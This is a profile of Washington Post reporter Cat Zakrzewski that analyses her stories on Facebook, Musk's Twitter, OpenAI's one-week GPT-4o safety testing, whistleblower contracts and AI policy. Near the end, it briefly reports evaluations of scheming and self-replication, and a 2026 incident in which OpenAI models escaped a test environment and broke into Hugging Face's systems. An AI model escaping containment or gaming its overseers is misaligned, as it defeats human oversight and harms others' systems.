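# Cat Zakrzewski, Washington Post reporter on technology policy and the White House

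## Her career, from Northwestern University to the White House team

Cat Zakrzewski is an American journalist who covers the White House for The Washington Post. She joined the paper in August 2018 to start The Technology 202, a daily newsletter on technology and government. She became a technology policy reporter in July 2021 and moved to the White House team in January 2025. Her assignment there is to cover how technology billionaires are shaping the Trump administration, according to *Zakrzewski joining Washington Post White House team* (Roush, 2025), published by the business journalism trade site Talking Biz News.

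She has never covered only artificial intelligence, but it has come up in each of her jobs at the Post. It was one of several topics in the newsletter, then the subject of stories about OpenAI that she co-wrote in July 2024, and she now covers it as part of her White House reporting. In June 2026, *Trump signs order designed to give government early look* (Duncan and Zakrzewski, 2026) described an executive order (a president's written instruction to federal agencies) that invites AI companies to show the government powerful new models before release.

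### Education and first jobs

Zakrzewski graduated from Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism. As an intern for the Boston Globe in Washington, she covered the Massachusetts congressional delegation with a focus on technology policy. She also wrote about technology policy for TechCrunch, a news site for the startup industry, and interned on the Chicago Sun-Times's homicide watch. These details come from the hiring notice that Talking Biz News ran in 2018.

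Her first long job was at the Wall Street Journal, where she covered venture capital for Wall Street Journal Pro, the paper's service for professional readers. She worked from San Francisco for about two and a half years; a profile on me.sh dates the job from December 2015 to August 2018. In 2017 she spent two months reporting in Berlin on an Arthur F. Burns fellowship, an exchange programme for journalists from Germany and North America.

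Three Washington Post editors announced her hiring in August 2018, writing that her "experience and sourcing in Silicon Valley" would inform coverage of Congress, the regulatory agencies and the White House (Seven Letter, 2018). She started on 20 August.

### The Technology 202

The "202" in the name is Washington's telephone area code. James Hohmann launched The Daily 202, a politics newsletter, in 2015, and by 2021 it reached hundreds of thousands of people, many of them far from the capital (Axios, *Olivier Knox to take over Washington Post's "Daily 202" newsletter*, 2021). The Post built a family of specialised newsletters around it, on health, finance, energy and cybersecurity. The technology newsletter was due in October 2018 but launched on 4 December (Roush, *Washington Post starts a tech newsletter*, 2018). Its planned subjects included White House and congressional initiatives,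 regulators, privacy, lobbying, AI and the culture of the industry.

Each 202 newsletter opened with a reported story by its main author, as Digiday's *The Washington Post expands PowerPost, its newsletters for DC power players’ inboxes* describes, followed by a digest of other people's work. The Technology 202 came out five days a week, and its digest collected articles from around the web and posts from Twitter. Zakrzewski was to work in Washington while Congress was in session and also report from the West Coast. The Post also published every issue on its website. Rachel Van Dongen, the editor of the 202 newsletters, wanted enough scoops to compete for space on the home page, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post’s newsletter brand, 202, is outgrowing the inbox*. Fourteen people worked on the newsletters full time, twice as many as a year earlier.

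Zakrzewski and her one researcher, Tonya Riley, produced five issues of the newsletter a week, a schedule that leaves little time for long investigations. The stories for which the Post later praised her all seem to date from after she left the newsletter.

She also ran a panel called the Technology 202 Network. MediaPost's *'WaPo' Technology 202 Network Joins Tech, Consumer, Government Leaders* described it as an invitation-only group of more than 100 people whom Zakrzewski regularly surveyed on topics such as privacy, election integrity and AI. Members came from companies including Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Uber and TikTok, and also included AOL founder Steve Case and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. The surveys showed readers what influential people in the field thought, but the panel was not representative of the public, and many members worked for companies whose regulation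 the newsletter covered.

The newsletter probably didn't cover AI much. In June 2021 three Post editors summed up her two and a half years on it in a notice that Roush (2021) reproduced in *Washington Post names Zakrzewski its tech policy reporter*. They listed antitrust, social media regulation, privacy, the digital divide, the pandemic, elections, race and the companies' handling of Donald Trump's accounts, but not AI. ChatGPT's release was still more than a year away, and Washington's disputes with technology companies were mostly about monopoly and speech.

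Cristiano Lima, who came from Politico and now uses the name Lima-Strong, took over the newsletter on 26 July 2021, the day Zakrzewski began her new job, according to an announcement also carried by Talking Biz News. *Washington Post's Technology 202 newsletter has 100K subscribers* (Roush, 2022) reports that it passed 100,000 subscribers the following spring. The Post had declined to give subscriber numbers for the 202 newsletters in 2018, so it is unclear how much of that audience Zakrzewski had built and how much Lima-Strong added. Will Oremus, a technology reporter at the paper, later joined as co-writer, according to Talking Biz News. At some point the Post renamed the newsletter the Tech Brief, and Tech Policy Press' *Cristiano Lima-Strong* lists it under that name.

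### Facebook outside the United States

When the Post moved Zakrzewski to the White House team in 2025, its notice of the move highlighted three subjects from her policy reporting: Facebook's failure to deal with hate speech and disinformation in the Global South, Elon Musk's overhaul of the safety teams at Twitter, and technology companies' secretive use of their influence in Washington. The notice gave no headlines, but there is a story that fits each subject.

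The Facebook story appeared less than three months into the new job. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed a large collection of Facebook's internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and a consortium of news organisations reviewed redacted copies. The Post, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times all published stories on Facebook in India over the same October weekend in 2021, as NDTV reported, and the Associated Press followed on the Monday with *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India* (Saaliq and Pathi, 2021). The Post also had some documents of its own and more than a dozen interviews with former employees and industry experts. News India Times reprinted the full text without a byline as *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*; the Post's 2025 notice credits the work to Zakrzewski and unnamed colleagues.

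The story opens with a test that two Facebook employees began in February 2019. They set up an account for an invented 21-year-old woman in northern India and watched what the site showed her. At first it was soft pornography and harmless material. After violence broke out in Kashmir and India launched airstrikes, the feed filled with propaganda for Prime Minister Narendra Modi and hatred of Muslims, none of which the user had asked for. An internal memo called the result an "integrity nightmare". The reporters also described the experience of Junaid, a Kashmiri student whose real feed had filled with similar messages at about the same time.

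One test account is weak evidence about a site with hundreds of millions of Indian users, and the reporters also examined spending and language coverage. According to a 2020 summary, Facebook allocated 84% of its misinformation budget, measured by "global remit/language coverage", to the United States, which had less than 10% of its daily users. The other 16% went to the "Rest of World", which included France and Italy as well as India. The figure therefore shows how far Facebook favoured its home country over all others, including rich ones, and is weaker evidence about poor countries in particular.

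A June 2020 audit by a Facebook employee listed countries, including Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia, where the company had no software that could parse the local language and find posts about covid-19. In Ethiopia, months before a civil war, Facebook had no way to automatically flag hate speech in the two most widely spoken languages. For Pakistan, instead of translating its rules into Urdu, the company had flipped the English text so that it ran from right to left.

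The reporters also used Myanmar as a comparison. After United Nations investigators connected Facebook to the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, the company poured staff and money into the country from 2018, expanded its list of local slurs and caught thousands of them. A former employee said many of the tools were used only in Myanmar because there was less incentive to do the same work in countries that drew less attention. If so, the gaps elsewhere had more to do with priorities than with technical difficulty.

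Facebook's spokesperson, Dani Lever, responded that the company had made progress, had teams reviewing content in over 70 languages and had hired people with experience of Myanmar and Ethiopia. Lever said the test account had led to a deeper analysis of the recommendation systems. According to an internal document, Facebook had no algorithms for detecting hate speech in Hindi or Bengali, but the company said it had introduced them in 2018 and 2020. The reporters printed both claims without resolving the conflict. The document may have been written before the algorithms were introduced.

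The evidence is less complete for the headline's claim about "fueling hate speech and violence in India". Members of a network of civil society groups warned Facebook in 2018 and 2019 that hatred on the site could set off large-scale violence. Riots in Delhi in 2020 killed more than 50 people, most of them Muslims, and the same network said that calls to violence stayed up after users flagged them. Facebook said it had removed content that praised or supported the violence. This is a strong case that the company had been warned of the danger, but nobody in the story measured how much the posts added to the killing.

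### The money behind American Edge

In May 2022, Zakrzewski and Elizabeth Dwoskin reported on American Edge, an advocacy group campaigning against antitrust bills in Congress that would have restrained the largest technology companies. ArnoldIT's *American Edge* (2022) gives the headline as "Facebook Quietly Bankrolled Small, Grassroots Groups to Fight Its Battles in Washington".

Facebook had never hidden that it gave the group money. In 2020 its spokesperson Andy Stone told the Post's Tony Romm that the company was one of many funders, as Pixel Envy's *Reporting Live From This Glass House* recounts. Zakrzewski and Dwoskin had the group's tax return for 10 December 2019 to 31 October 2020, which showed a single donation, of $4 million. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* used the same return to infer that, since Facebook had said it was contributing, the donation was Facebook's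 and the group had no other funders in that period.

American Edge used the money for a campaign that looked like local opinion. It placed opinion pieces in regional newspapers, commissioned studies and worked with minority business associations, conservative think tanks and former national security officials. A fair part of Facebook's money seems to have gone back to the company through advertising. American Edge spent almost $2 million on Facebook advertisements and more than $70,000 on Google's, according to the summary in the Washington Examiner's *Facebook secretly funded campaign to kill anti-Big Tech legislation*.

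The return covers less than eleven months. It refutes "one of many funders" for 2020, but on its own it cannot show who was paying by the time the bills came up for serious debate. The Tech Transparency Project belongs to a larger nonprofit, Campaign for Accountability, which announced the analysis of the records in *TTP Investigation* (2022). Pixel Envy, which had earlier written about that nonprofit's own donors, wanted advocacy groups of every kind to name their significant funders.

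### Twitter's safety team under Musk

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. On 22 November, Zakrzewski, Faiz Siddiqui and Joseph Menn reported in the Post on what had happened since to Trust and Safety, the team that wrote and applied the site's rules on abuse. Oremus and Jeremy B. Merrill contributed. The article drew on company documents and more than a dozen sources, including current and former Twitter staff and members of Musk's circle, all of whom stayed anonymous for fear of retribution. The Anchorage Daily News carries the full text as *Musk’s ‘free speech’ agenda dismantles safety work at Twitter, insiders say* (2022).

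By their count the team had shrunk from 120 people to dozens. Musk fired its long-time head, Vijaya Gadde, on his first night. The next day he demanded the return of the Babylon Bee, a satirical site that Twitter had suspended over a tweet about a transgender official. Yoel Roth, now the most senior person on the team, persuaded him to wait for a new policy, and Musk announced that Twitter would make no major decisions on accounts until he had formed a council to advise on them. Three weeks later, with no sign of the council, he restored the Babylon Bee's account with little explanation, and then Trump's after a poll of users.

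The best evidence in the story concerns the paid check mark. Twitter had used check marks to show that prominent accounts were genuine, and Musk wanted to sell them for $7.99. Employees warned in a seven-page memo, which Musk reviewed, that impostors would use the marks to pose as world leaders, brands and election officials. He agreed to wait until after the midterm elections. The marks went on sale on 9 November, and fake accounts for President Biden and the basketball player LeBron James appeared. Roth resigned on 10 November, and the company stopped new sign-ups within 48 hours of the launch. Because employees wrote the warning before the launch, this part of the story does not depend on the memories of angry former staff.

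Musk, Twitter and Gadde did not respond to the reporters' requests for comment. Roth only referred them to an opinion piece he had already published in the New York Times, in which he criticised Musk's rule by edict but also conceded that the old system of moderation could lack legitimacy.

For Fox News, Hays (2022), in *Elon Musk ‘dismantles safety work at Twitter,’ makes employees ‘cry’*, treated the story as an argument against Musk that portrayed him as callous. Hays has a point about tone. The reporters call Musk "notoriously mercurial and impatient" in their own voice, show employees in tears twice, and quote mostly people who were on the losing side. But they also include much that helps Musk: he approved Roth's plan for protecting the Brazilian election, backed down over the Babylon Bee at first, and laid off 15% of Roth's team when the company as a whole lost half its staff. They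 also wrote that Election Day passed without major crises.

### What a byline can tell a reader

Zakrzewski wrote her best-known stories with different co-authors. She worked with Dwoskin on American Edge, with Siddiqui and Menn on Twitter, and with Ian Duncan on the 2026 executive order. The changing bylines suggest teams formed for particular stories more than a standing partnership. Oremus contributed to the Twitter story and also wrote for the newsletter she had founded.

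A byline names the people who reported and wrote a story and who answer for it. It doesn't show which of them found the memo or persuaded the source to talk, or what any of them thinks should be done about Facebook or Musk. Even a loaded phrase like "notoriously mercurial" went through three writers and their editors, so outsiders can't attribute it to one of them. The choice of subject is also a poor guide to a reporter's views, because editors assign beats.

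The Post staffs news and opinion separately. When Hohmann became an opinion columnist in 2021, he gave up The Daily 202, and Olivier Knox took it over. The 202 newsletters still blur the line a little for readers. Their writers had the broadcaster's title of "anchor", which a Post spokesperson told Scire (2021) was interchangeable with "author". In September 2021, after Zakrzewski had moved on, the paper put its newsletter writers' faces in a marketing campaign. "We're leaning into personalities," Van Dongen said in Axios' *Washington Post expands 202 newsletter franchise* (2021). A familiar face can make reported analysis feel like a personal view, but the newsletter writers were still working as reporters.

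Her public appearances add little evidence of what she believes. She has moderated events for Washington Post Live, the paper's live interview series, but a moderator's questions are no better evidence of belief than a news story is. Her page on Podbean, a podcast host, contains only a short biography.

### The White House team

Talking Biz News announced the move on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration. Several online profiles are out of date. The me.sh page still lists her as national technology policy correspondent, a title it dates from August 2023, and Podbean's profile still describes her as writing The Technology 202, which she left in 2021.

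Reporters on her old beat have since left the Post. Lima-Strong went to Tech Policy Press in February 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Washington Post’s Lima-Strong joining Tech Policy Press*). The paper's layoffs in February 2026 included Eva Dou, a technology policy reporter who, according to Talking Biz News, had covered the subject in Washington, the courts and state legislatures. Zakrzewski was still at the paper that June, when her story with Duncan on the AI order appeared. The story disclosed that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

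## Her reporting on whether AI companies keep their safety promises

On 12 and 13 July 2024 the Post published two stories by Zakrzewski, Pranshu Verma and Nitasha Tiku about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The first reported that OpenAI had hurried the safety tests on a new model to meet a launch date. The second reported a complaint that the company's contracts illegally discouraged employees from taking concerns to the government.

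### The promises

In July 2023 OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, with no legal penalty for breaking them. It promised to test new versions of its technology rigorously so that they would not, for example, teach people to build bioweapons or help hackers develop new attacks. More than a dozen companies made the pledge that year, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir, according to the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper that reprinted the 12 July story. The White House said the pledge would last until similar regulation came into force.

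OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. The framework is the company's own procedure for testing new models for catastrophic risks, meaning events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI presented it as one way of meeting the July commitments.

Testers score each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. On weapons, for instance, a model scores medium if it gives existing experts meaningful help in making a known threat, and high if it does the same for anyone with basic training in the field. The team tests models with and without safeguards. OpenAI may release a model only if it scores medium or lower with the safeguards on, and may develop it further only if it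 scores high or lower.

A Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leaders reviews the results and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. Outside auditors check the results if the advisory group, the leadership or the board wants them to. The framework sets no minimum length for testing. OpenAI planned yearly safety drills, partly to see how its responses would hold up under "the pressures of our business or our culture".

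### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework. The Sun Journal's reprint of the story about the model's testing has no byline, but two Massachusetts Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), cited the original in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They credited it to Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski and gave the headline as *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*.

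Three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, told the reporters that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the new tests. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party to celebrate the product. One of the sources said the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and that "we basically failed at the process."

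The reporters also spoke to a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who was anonymous too but defended the company. His account is the most useful in the story because he had no reason to exaggerate the problem. He confirmed that the evaluations took one week and said that was enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it".

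He also described preparations that the other sources had not mentioned. In April he had warned company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be limited time to analyse the results.

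OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Held said the company had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

The party is the most memorable detail but probably the weakest evidence. Under its fallback plan, OpenAI would have launched some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found, so the party invitation didn't show that it had already chosen which one. The invitation does suggest that the date was fixed and the testing had to fit around it.

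Fortune (2024) later reported from its own sources that staff had nine days to test the model's safety. The two figures may count different things, and some of the sources may be the same people, but both accounts describe a rush. Comments from two other critics in the Post story are weaker evidence of this rush than they seem. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", had led a different safety team. William Saunders, who described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests.

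### From a hurried week to the case against self-policing

The reporters wrote that the episode raised questions about the government's "reliance on self-policing by tech companies". They left the firmer conclusion to Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, who called it inherently risky to let companies set their own safety standards. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

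- OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously.
- It squeezed the tests on GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date.
- No outside body was in a position to check whether the testing was good enough.
- So it is risky for the government to rely on companies to police themselves.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI made the promise, but "rigorously" is hard to define. Neither the pledge as the reporters described it nor the framework said how long testing should take, and a short, well-prepared test might be more rigorous than a long, disorganised one. The story shows that OpenAI hurried, but not that it broke its promise. Within three weeks, the Post made a stronger claim. In a follow-up to which Zakrzewski contributed, reprinted by the Press Herald as *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), it stated that the company had sped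 through testing, "undermining a July 2023 safety pledge", but gave no new evidence about the tests to support this.

The shortened testing schedule is well supported, since OpenAI conceded it. The company replied that a week was enough to complete the tests. But making sense of a surprising result is harder than finishing the tests, and the advisory group had little time for it. The fallback plan helps only if a week of testing would have exposed a problem. The reporters acknowledged that staff expected the model to pass, which makes the hurry easier to understand. That expectation is still a poor reason to test less carefully, because the tests are meant to catch cases in which the staff are wrong.

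The argument about outside checks is fairly well supported for May 2024. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o between early March and late June, so some of the testing preceded the launch. But OpenAI organised this testing, and the testers concentrated on the risks of the voice features. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model's dangerous capabilities only after OpenAI had released the text version. Under the framework, only the company's leadership and board could stop a release. In its February 2025 account of how it met its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still credited its internal Safety Advisory Group with providing "structured oversight".

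A defender of self-policing could reasonably describe the same events as a company correcting itself, since employees objected, managers prepared a fallback, the model passed, and OpenAI said it would allow more time. But the public learned of this only because people inside the company talked to reporters despite fearing retaliation.

None of this is evidence that GPT-4o was dangerous. The word "failed" in the headline came from a source describing the process, and no one in the story claimed that the model had failed a safety test. OpenAI's system card rates the model low risk for cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion. That made its overall rating medium, which allowed release. Given ten attempts at each hacking competition task, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of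 tasks that tested whether it could copy and sustain itself, though it completed some of the steps. Its political messages were more persuasive than professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall.

These are OpenAI's own scores, and the card came out on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. The outside results are also reassuring. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it measured, and Apollo thought GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning gaming its overseers to reach a goal. So the launch seems to have turned out fine, but GPT-4o was well short of the danger thresholds, and a one-week schedule would be much riskier for a model close to them.

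### The letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The next day, Verma, Zakrzewski and Tiku reported on whether employees could safely raise such concerns. *OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say* covered a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The letter referred to a formal complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed in June.

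In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox had already revealed that OpenAI required departing staff to sign nondisparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. Those who broke the agreements could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then announced that it would stop using and enforcing them. The whistleblowers' complaint concerned a narrower subject, contact with federal regulators. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains that an SEC rule bars companies from impeding people who want to tell the agency about possible securities violations.

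The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke the law in four ways:

- The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to waive the payments that federal law offers to whistleblowers.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even where the terms violated securities law.

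The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement with a nondisclosure clause, and to fine the company for each improper agreement. They also wanted OpenAI to tell past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC anonymously. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told the Post that the agreements had threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law.

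The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI acted illegally, but neither the Post, the SEC nor a court had found that it did. The story's text is careful about this, but the headline attributes the claim only in its last two words, as does the other version in circulation, The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). Both headlines also go beyond the legal claim. The SEC rule protects reports of securities violations, which would not cover every worry about a dangerous model. The case was about what the contracts threatened, and the reporters gave no example of an employee who had tried to contact a regulator and been stopped. The number of whistleblowers is also unclear. The letter was written on behalf of "one or more" of them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements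 with employees*, an Associated Press report that credits the Post with breaking the story.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, answered that its whistleblower policy protected "employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already changed its departure process to remove nondisparagement terms. Her statement addressed one of the four allegations fairly directly, but not the consent requirement or the waived payments.

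The Post disclosed that it got the letter from the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, and quoted him criticising OpenAI's agreements. Readers can check the reporters' summary against the letter, which both the Post and the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto (2024), put online.

### What followed

Three letters from members of Congress to Altman cite the Post's reporting. Four Democrats and an independent sent the first on 22 July (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They cited both Post stories, two from the New York Times and one from Vox, but only the 12 July Post story when they asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release. They also asked for documents on how the company planned to meet its White House commitments.

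Grassley (2024), written on 1 August, relied on both stories but misreported one. Grassley wrote that multiple employees had admitted that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. Both words came from one representative, who used "skirted" in a denial: "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]." Grassley also wrote that, according to the article, the GPT-4o episode had prompted employees to speak out. The reporters had described an open letter that employees signed in June, but did not say what prompted it. Grassley's office had the whistleblowers' letter before the Post did, so he might well have pursued their complaint without any story.

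A week later Warren and Trahan used the 12 July story to ask whether OpenAI had changed its review process since GPT-4o. They also asked which document governs if OpenAI's handbook conflicts with its employee contracts, a good question because OpenAI kept answering complaints about its contracts by pointing to its policies.

OpenAI's 31 July reply to the five senators is therefore a documented, though indirect, result of the reporting. The company said it had consulted more than 100 outside experts on GPT-4o's risks. It also said it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research over several years and, with some exceptions, would not enforce nondisparagement agreements, according to NDTV. Altman said that OpenAI had voided those terms in May and had never used its right to cancel anyone's equity. That change came before either Post story, so neither story caused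 it.

Kohn told the reporters that the SEC had responded to the complaint. They could not determine whether it had opened an investigation, and the agency did not answer their request for comment. In Congress, Warren and Trahan pointed to three whistleblower bills of their own, on covid-19, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC, all of which predated the stories. That September, Saunders told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he "lost faith" in OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own. Saunders (2024) called for independent oversight. He had already been criticising the company publicly before the Post quoted him.

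Later events are connected to the story only by timing. In January 2026, eighteen months after it appeared, OpenAI (2026) published its policy on raising concerns, which recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the SEC. The policy still forbids them to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. It provides much of what the whistleblowers had asked for, but OpenAI did not mention the Post or the complaint in its announcement.

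OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion, the one area in which GPT-4o had reached medium risk, from the risks it tracks. It also called for tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, whereas Held had promised extra time.

Under that version, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, that several experts thought the models had reached that level. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed, and one of the experts conceded that the definition was vague enough to argue over. Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote in a letter to OpenAI that its answers to his questions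 about the incident were "insufficient".

By then such documents were no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI wrote a separate one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The federal government still relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump said that he and leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported. The Post's 2024 questions about the Biden pledge also apply to this accord: who does the external reviews, whether they come before release, and what happens if a company skips them.

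### The Post's own ties

The Post has a partnership with OpenAI, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*, a reprint of a Post story from February 2026, discloses both connections. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

The available copies of the July 2024 stories carry no such note. A note could not have mentioned the OpenAI partnership, which the Post announced only in April 2025, but Bezos already owned the paper. There is no sign that either tie affected the coverage, though a suspicious reader could see a motive to be hard on OpenAI in 2024 and to go easy on it later. OpenAI itself has confirmed the central fact of the 12 July story, that the testing took a single week.

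## Her reporting on who shapes federal AI policy

OpenAI could set its own testing schedule for GPT-4o partly because Congress had not passed any rules on the subject. Zakrzewski had already spent more than a year covering Washington's attempts to write such rules and the people trying to influence them. Only one of the Post's AI stories since she joined the White House team in January 2025 can be firmly credited to her.

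### Congress and the regulators in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified to Congress for the first time, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus reported in *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause ‘harm to the world’* that he asked senators to regulate his industry. He wanted a new agency to set standards, along with tests of whether a model might start acting on its own and audits by independent experts. He was less receptive to demands that would have burdened OpenAI immediately. He sidestepped a proposal to make companies disclose their training data, and he would not promise Senator Marsha Blackburn that OpenAI would use artists' copyrighted work only with their consent.

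The reporters also wrote that about 60 lawmakers from both parties had dinner with Altman the night before the hearing, and that he showed them what ChatGPT could do. Their account of the dinner comes from one anonymous person who was in the room. After the hearing, Altman met privately with the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic minority leader.

The story describes Altman's friendly reception as a sign that his "charm offensive" had succeeded. That is plausible, but the story also contains other possible explanations. Senators regretted leaving social media companies alone for so long, and Altman brought specific proposals, whereas earlier technology executives had usually declined to endorse any. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to "tell us how to get this right". Senator Josh Hawley, however, warned that companies could capture a new agency, and Gary Marcus, a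 New York University professor emeritus who also testified, told the panel not to trust companies too readily.

Two months later, Zakrzewski broke the news that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI. *The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers* (Zakrzewski, 2023), which carries only her byline, revealed that the agency had sent the company a 20-page demand for records. Fortune (2023) credited the Post with reporting the investigation first and quoted from the FTC document, which the Post had published.

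The FTC asked about complaints that ChatGPT had made false or harmful statements about people. It also requested records of a bug that had shown some users other people's chat histories and payment details, and a list of the times OpenAI had held back a language model because of safety risks. A year later, Zakrzewski and her colleagues were asking a similar question about GPT-4o.

The document proved that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, but not that OpenAI had broken the law. It was also unclear how far the FTC's powers went. An updated version, The Washington Post's *FTC investigates OpenAI over data leak and ChatGPT’s inaccuracy* (2023), covers a House hearing on the same day. Republican Representative Dan Bishop asked FTC chair Lina Khan what authority the agency had to ask about disparaging statements, since defamation is usually a matter for state law. Khan answered that defamation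 was not the agency's focus, but that misusing people's private information to train AI could count as fraud or deception. Adam Kovacevich, head of the industry group Chamber of Progress, accepted that the FTC could police data security but doubted that it could police what ChatGPT says. Altman said OpenAI would cooperate and complained that the FTC's request had started "with a leak".

Both stories also covered Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation. In May he had no bill and no timetable. By July he had predicted a law within months, while telling reporters that regulating AI would be "very hard". On 13 September he brought technology executives, including Elon Musk, to a closed-door forum. In *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported Schumer's statement that he asked whether the government should regulate AI and everyone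 raised a hand. This was easy to agree on because nobody had to say which rules they would accept. It is unclear whether Zakrzewski wrote any of the Post's coverage of the forum.

### The draft order of July 2024

During the week of the 2024 Republican convention, the Post reported that allies of Donald Trump were drafting an executive order on AI for a possible second term. The trade site ITPro Today reprinted the full article, *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024), crediting The Washington Post but no individual reporter. A blog about AI in higher education names Zakrzewski (2024) as the only author, which is weak evidence that she wrote it, though nothing contradicts it.

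The draft had three main parts:

- A series of "Manhattan Projects", named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, would develop military technology.
- The government would immediately review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations".
- New "industry-led" agencies would evaluate AI models and secure AI systems against foreign adversaries.

Joe Biden's 2023 order had used emergency powers to require safety testing for the next generation of AI systems. The draft seemed to give industry much more control over evaluation, but the extent is unclear because the article quotes only a few phrases from it. The article does not explain who would run the agencies, whether companies would have to submit their models, or whether a bad result could stop a release.

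The article also doesn't establish who wrote the draft. One anonymous person said that employees of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank led by former Trump officials, had "been involved in the effort". AFPI's spokeswoman, Hilton Beckham, said the document did not represent its "official position" and was one of thousands of policy ideas the institute receives from around the country. Beckham's statement suggests that the draft came from outside AFPI, which is hard to reconcile with the anonymous source's account, but it isn't quite a denial that staff worked on it. The Trump campaign sent a link to a 2023 blog post saying that no policy was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his team.

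The article gives more detail about who stood to gain. Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI already had Pentagon contracts, and key executives at all three had supported Trump. Trump had recently attended a fundraiser at the home of David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and appeared on the podcast that Sacks hosts with other investors. Another host, Chamath Palihapitiya, wanted Trump's cabinet to include technical people like those now supporting him. None of this shows that the investors wrote the draft, but the group the article identified later gained influence over AI policy. Sacks became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, a former Scale AI executive, also took a leading part.

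### What the administration did

The review of regulations went ahead under Trump, who signed an order in January 2025 removing restrictions that Biden had placed on AI. CBS News' *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI* describes the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as part of the same effort. The plan directed agencies to find and dismantle unnecessary barriers to AI, according to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter. It also called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, which would include the OpenAI inquiry that Zakrzewski had revealed, if it was still open.

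This is the closest match with the draft and the least surprising. Much of it was predictable without a private document, because the Republican platform had publicly promised to repeal Biden's order.

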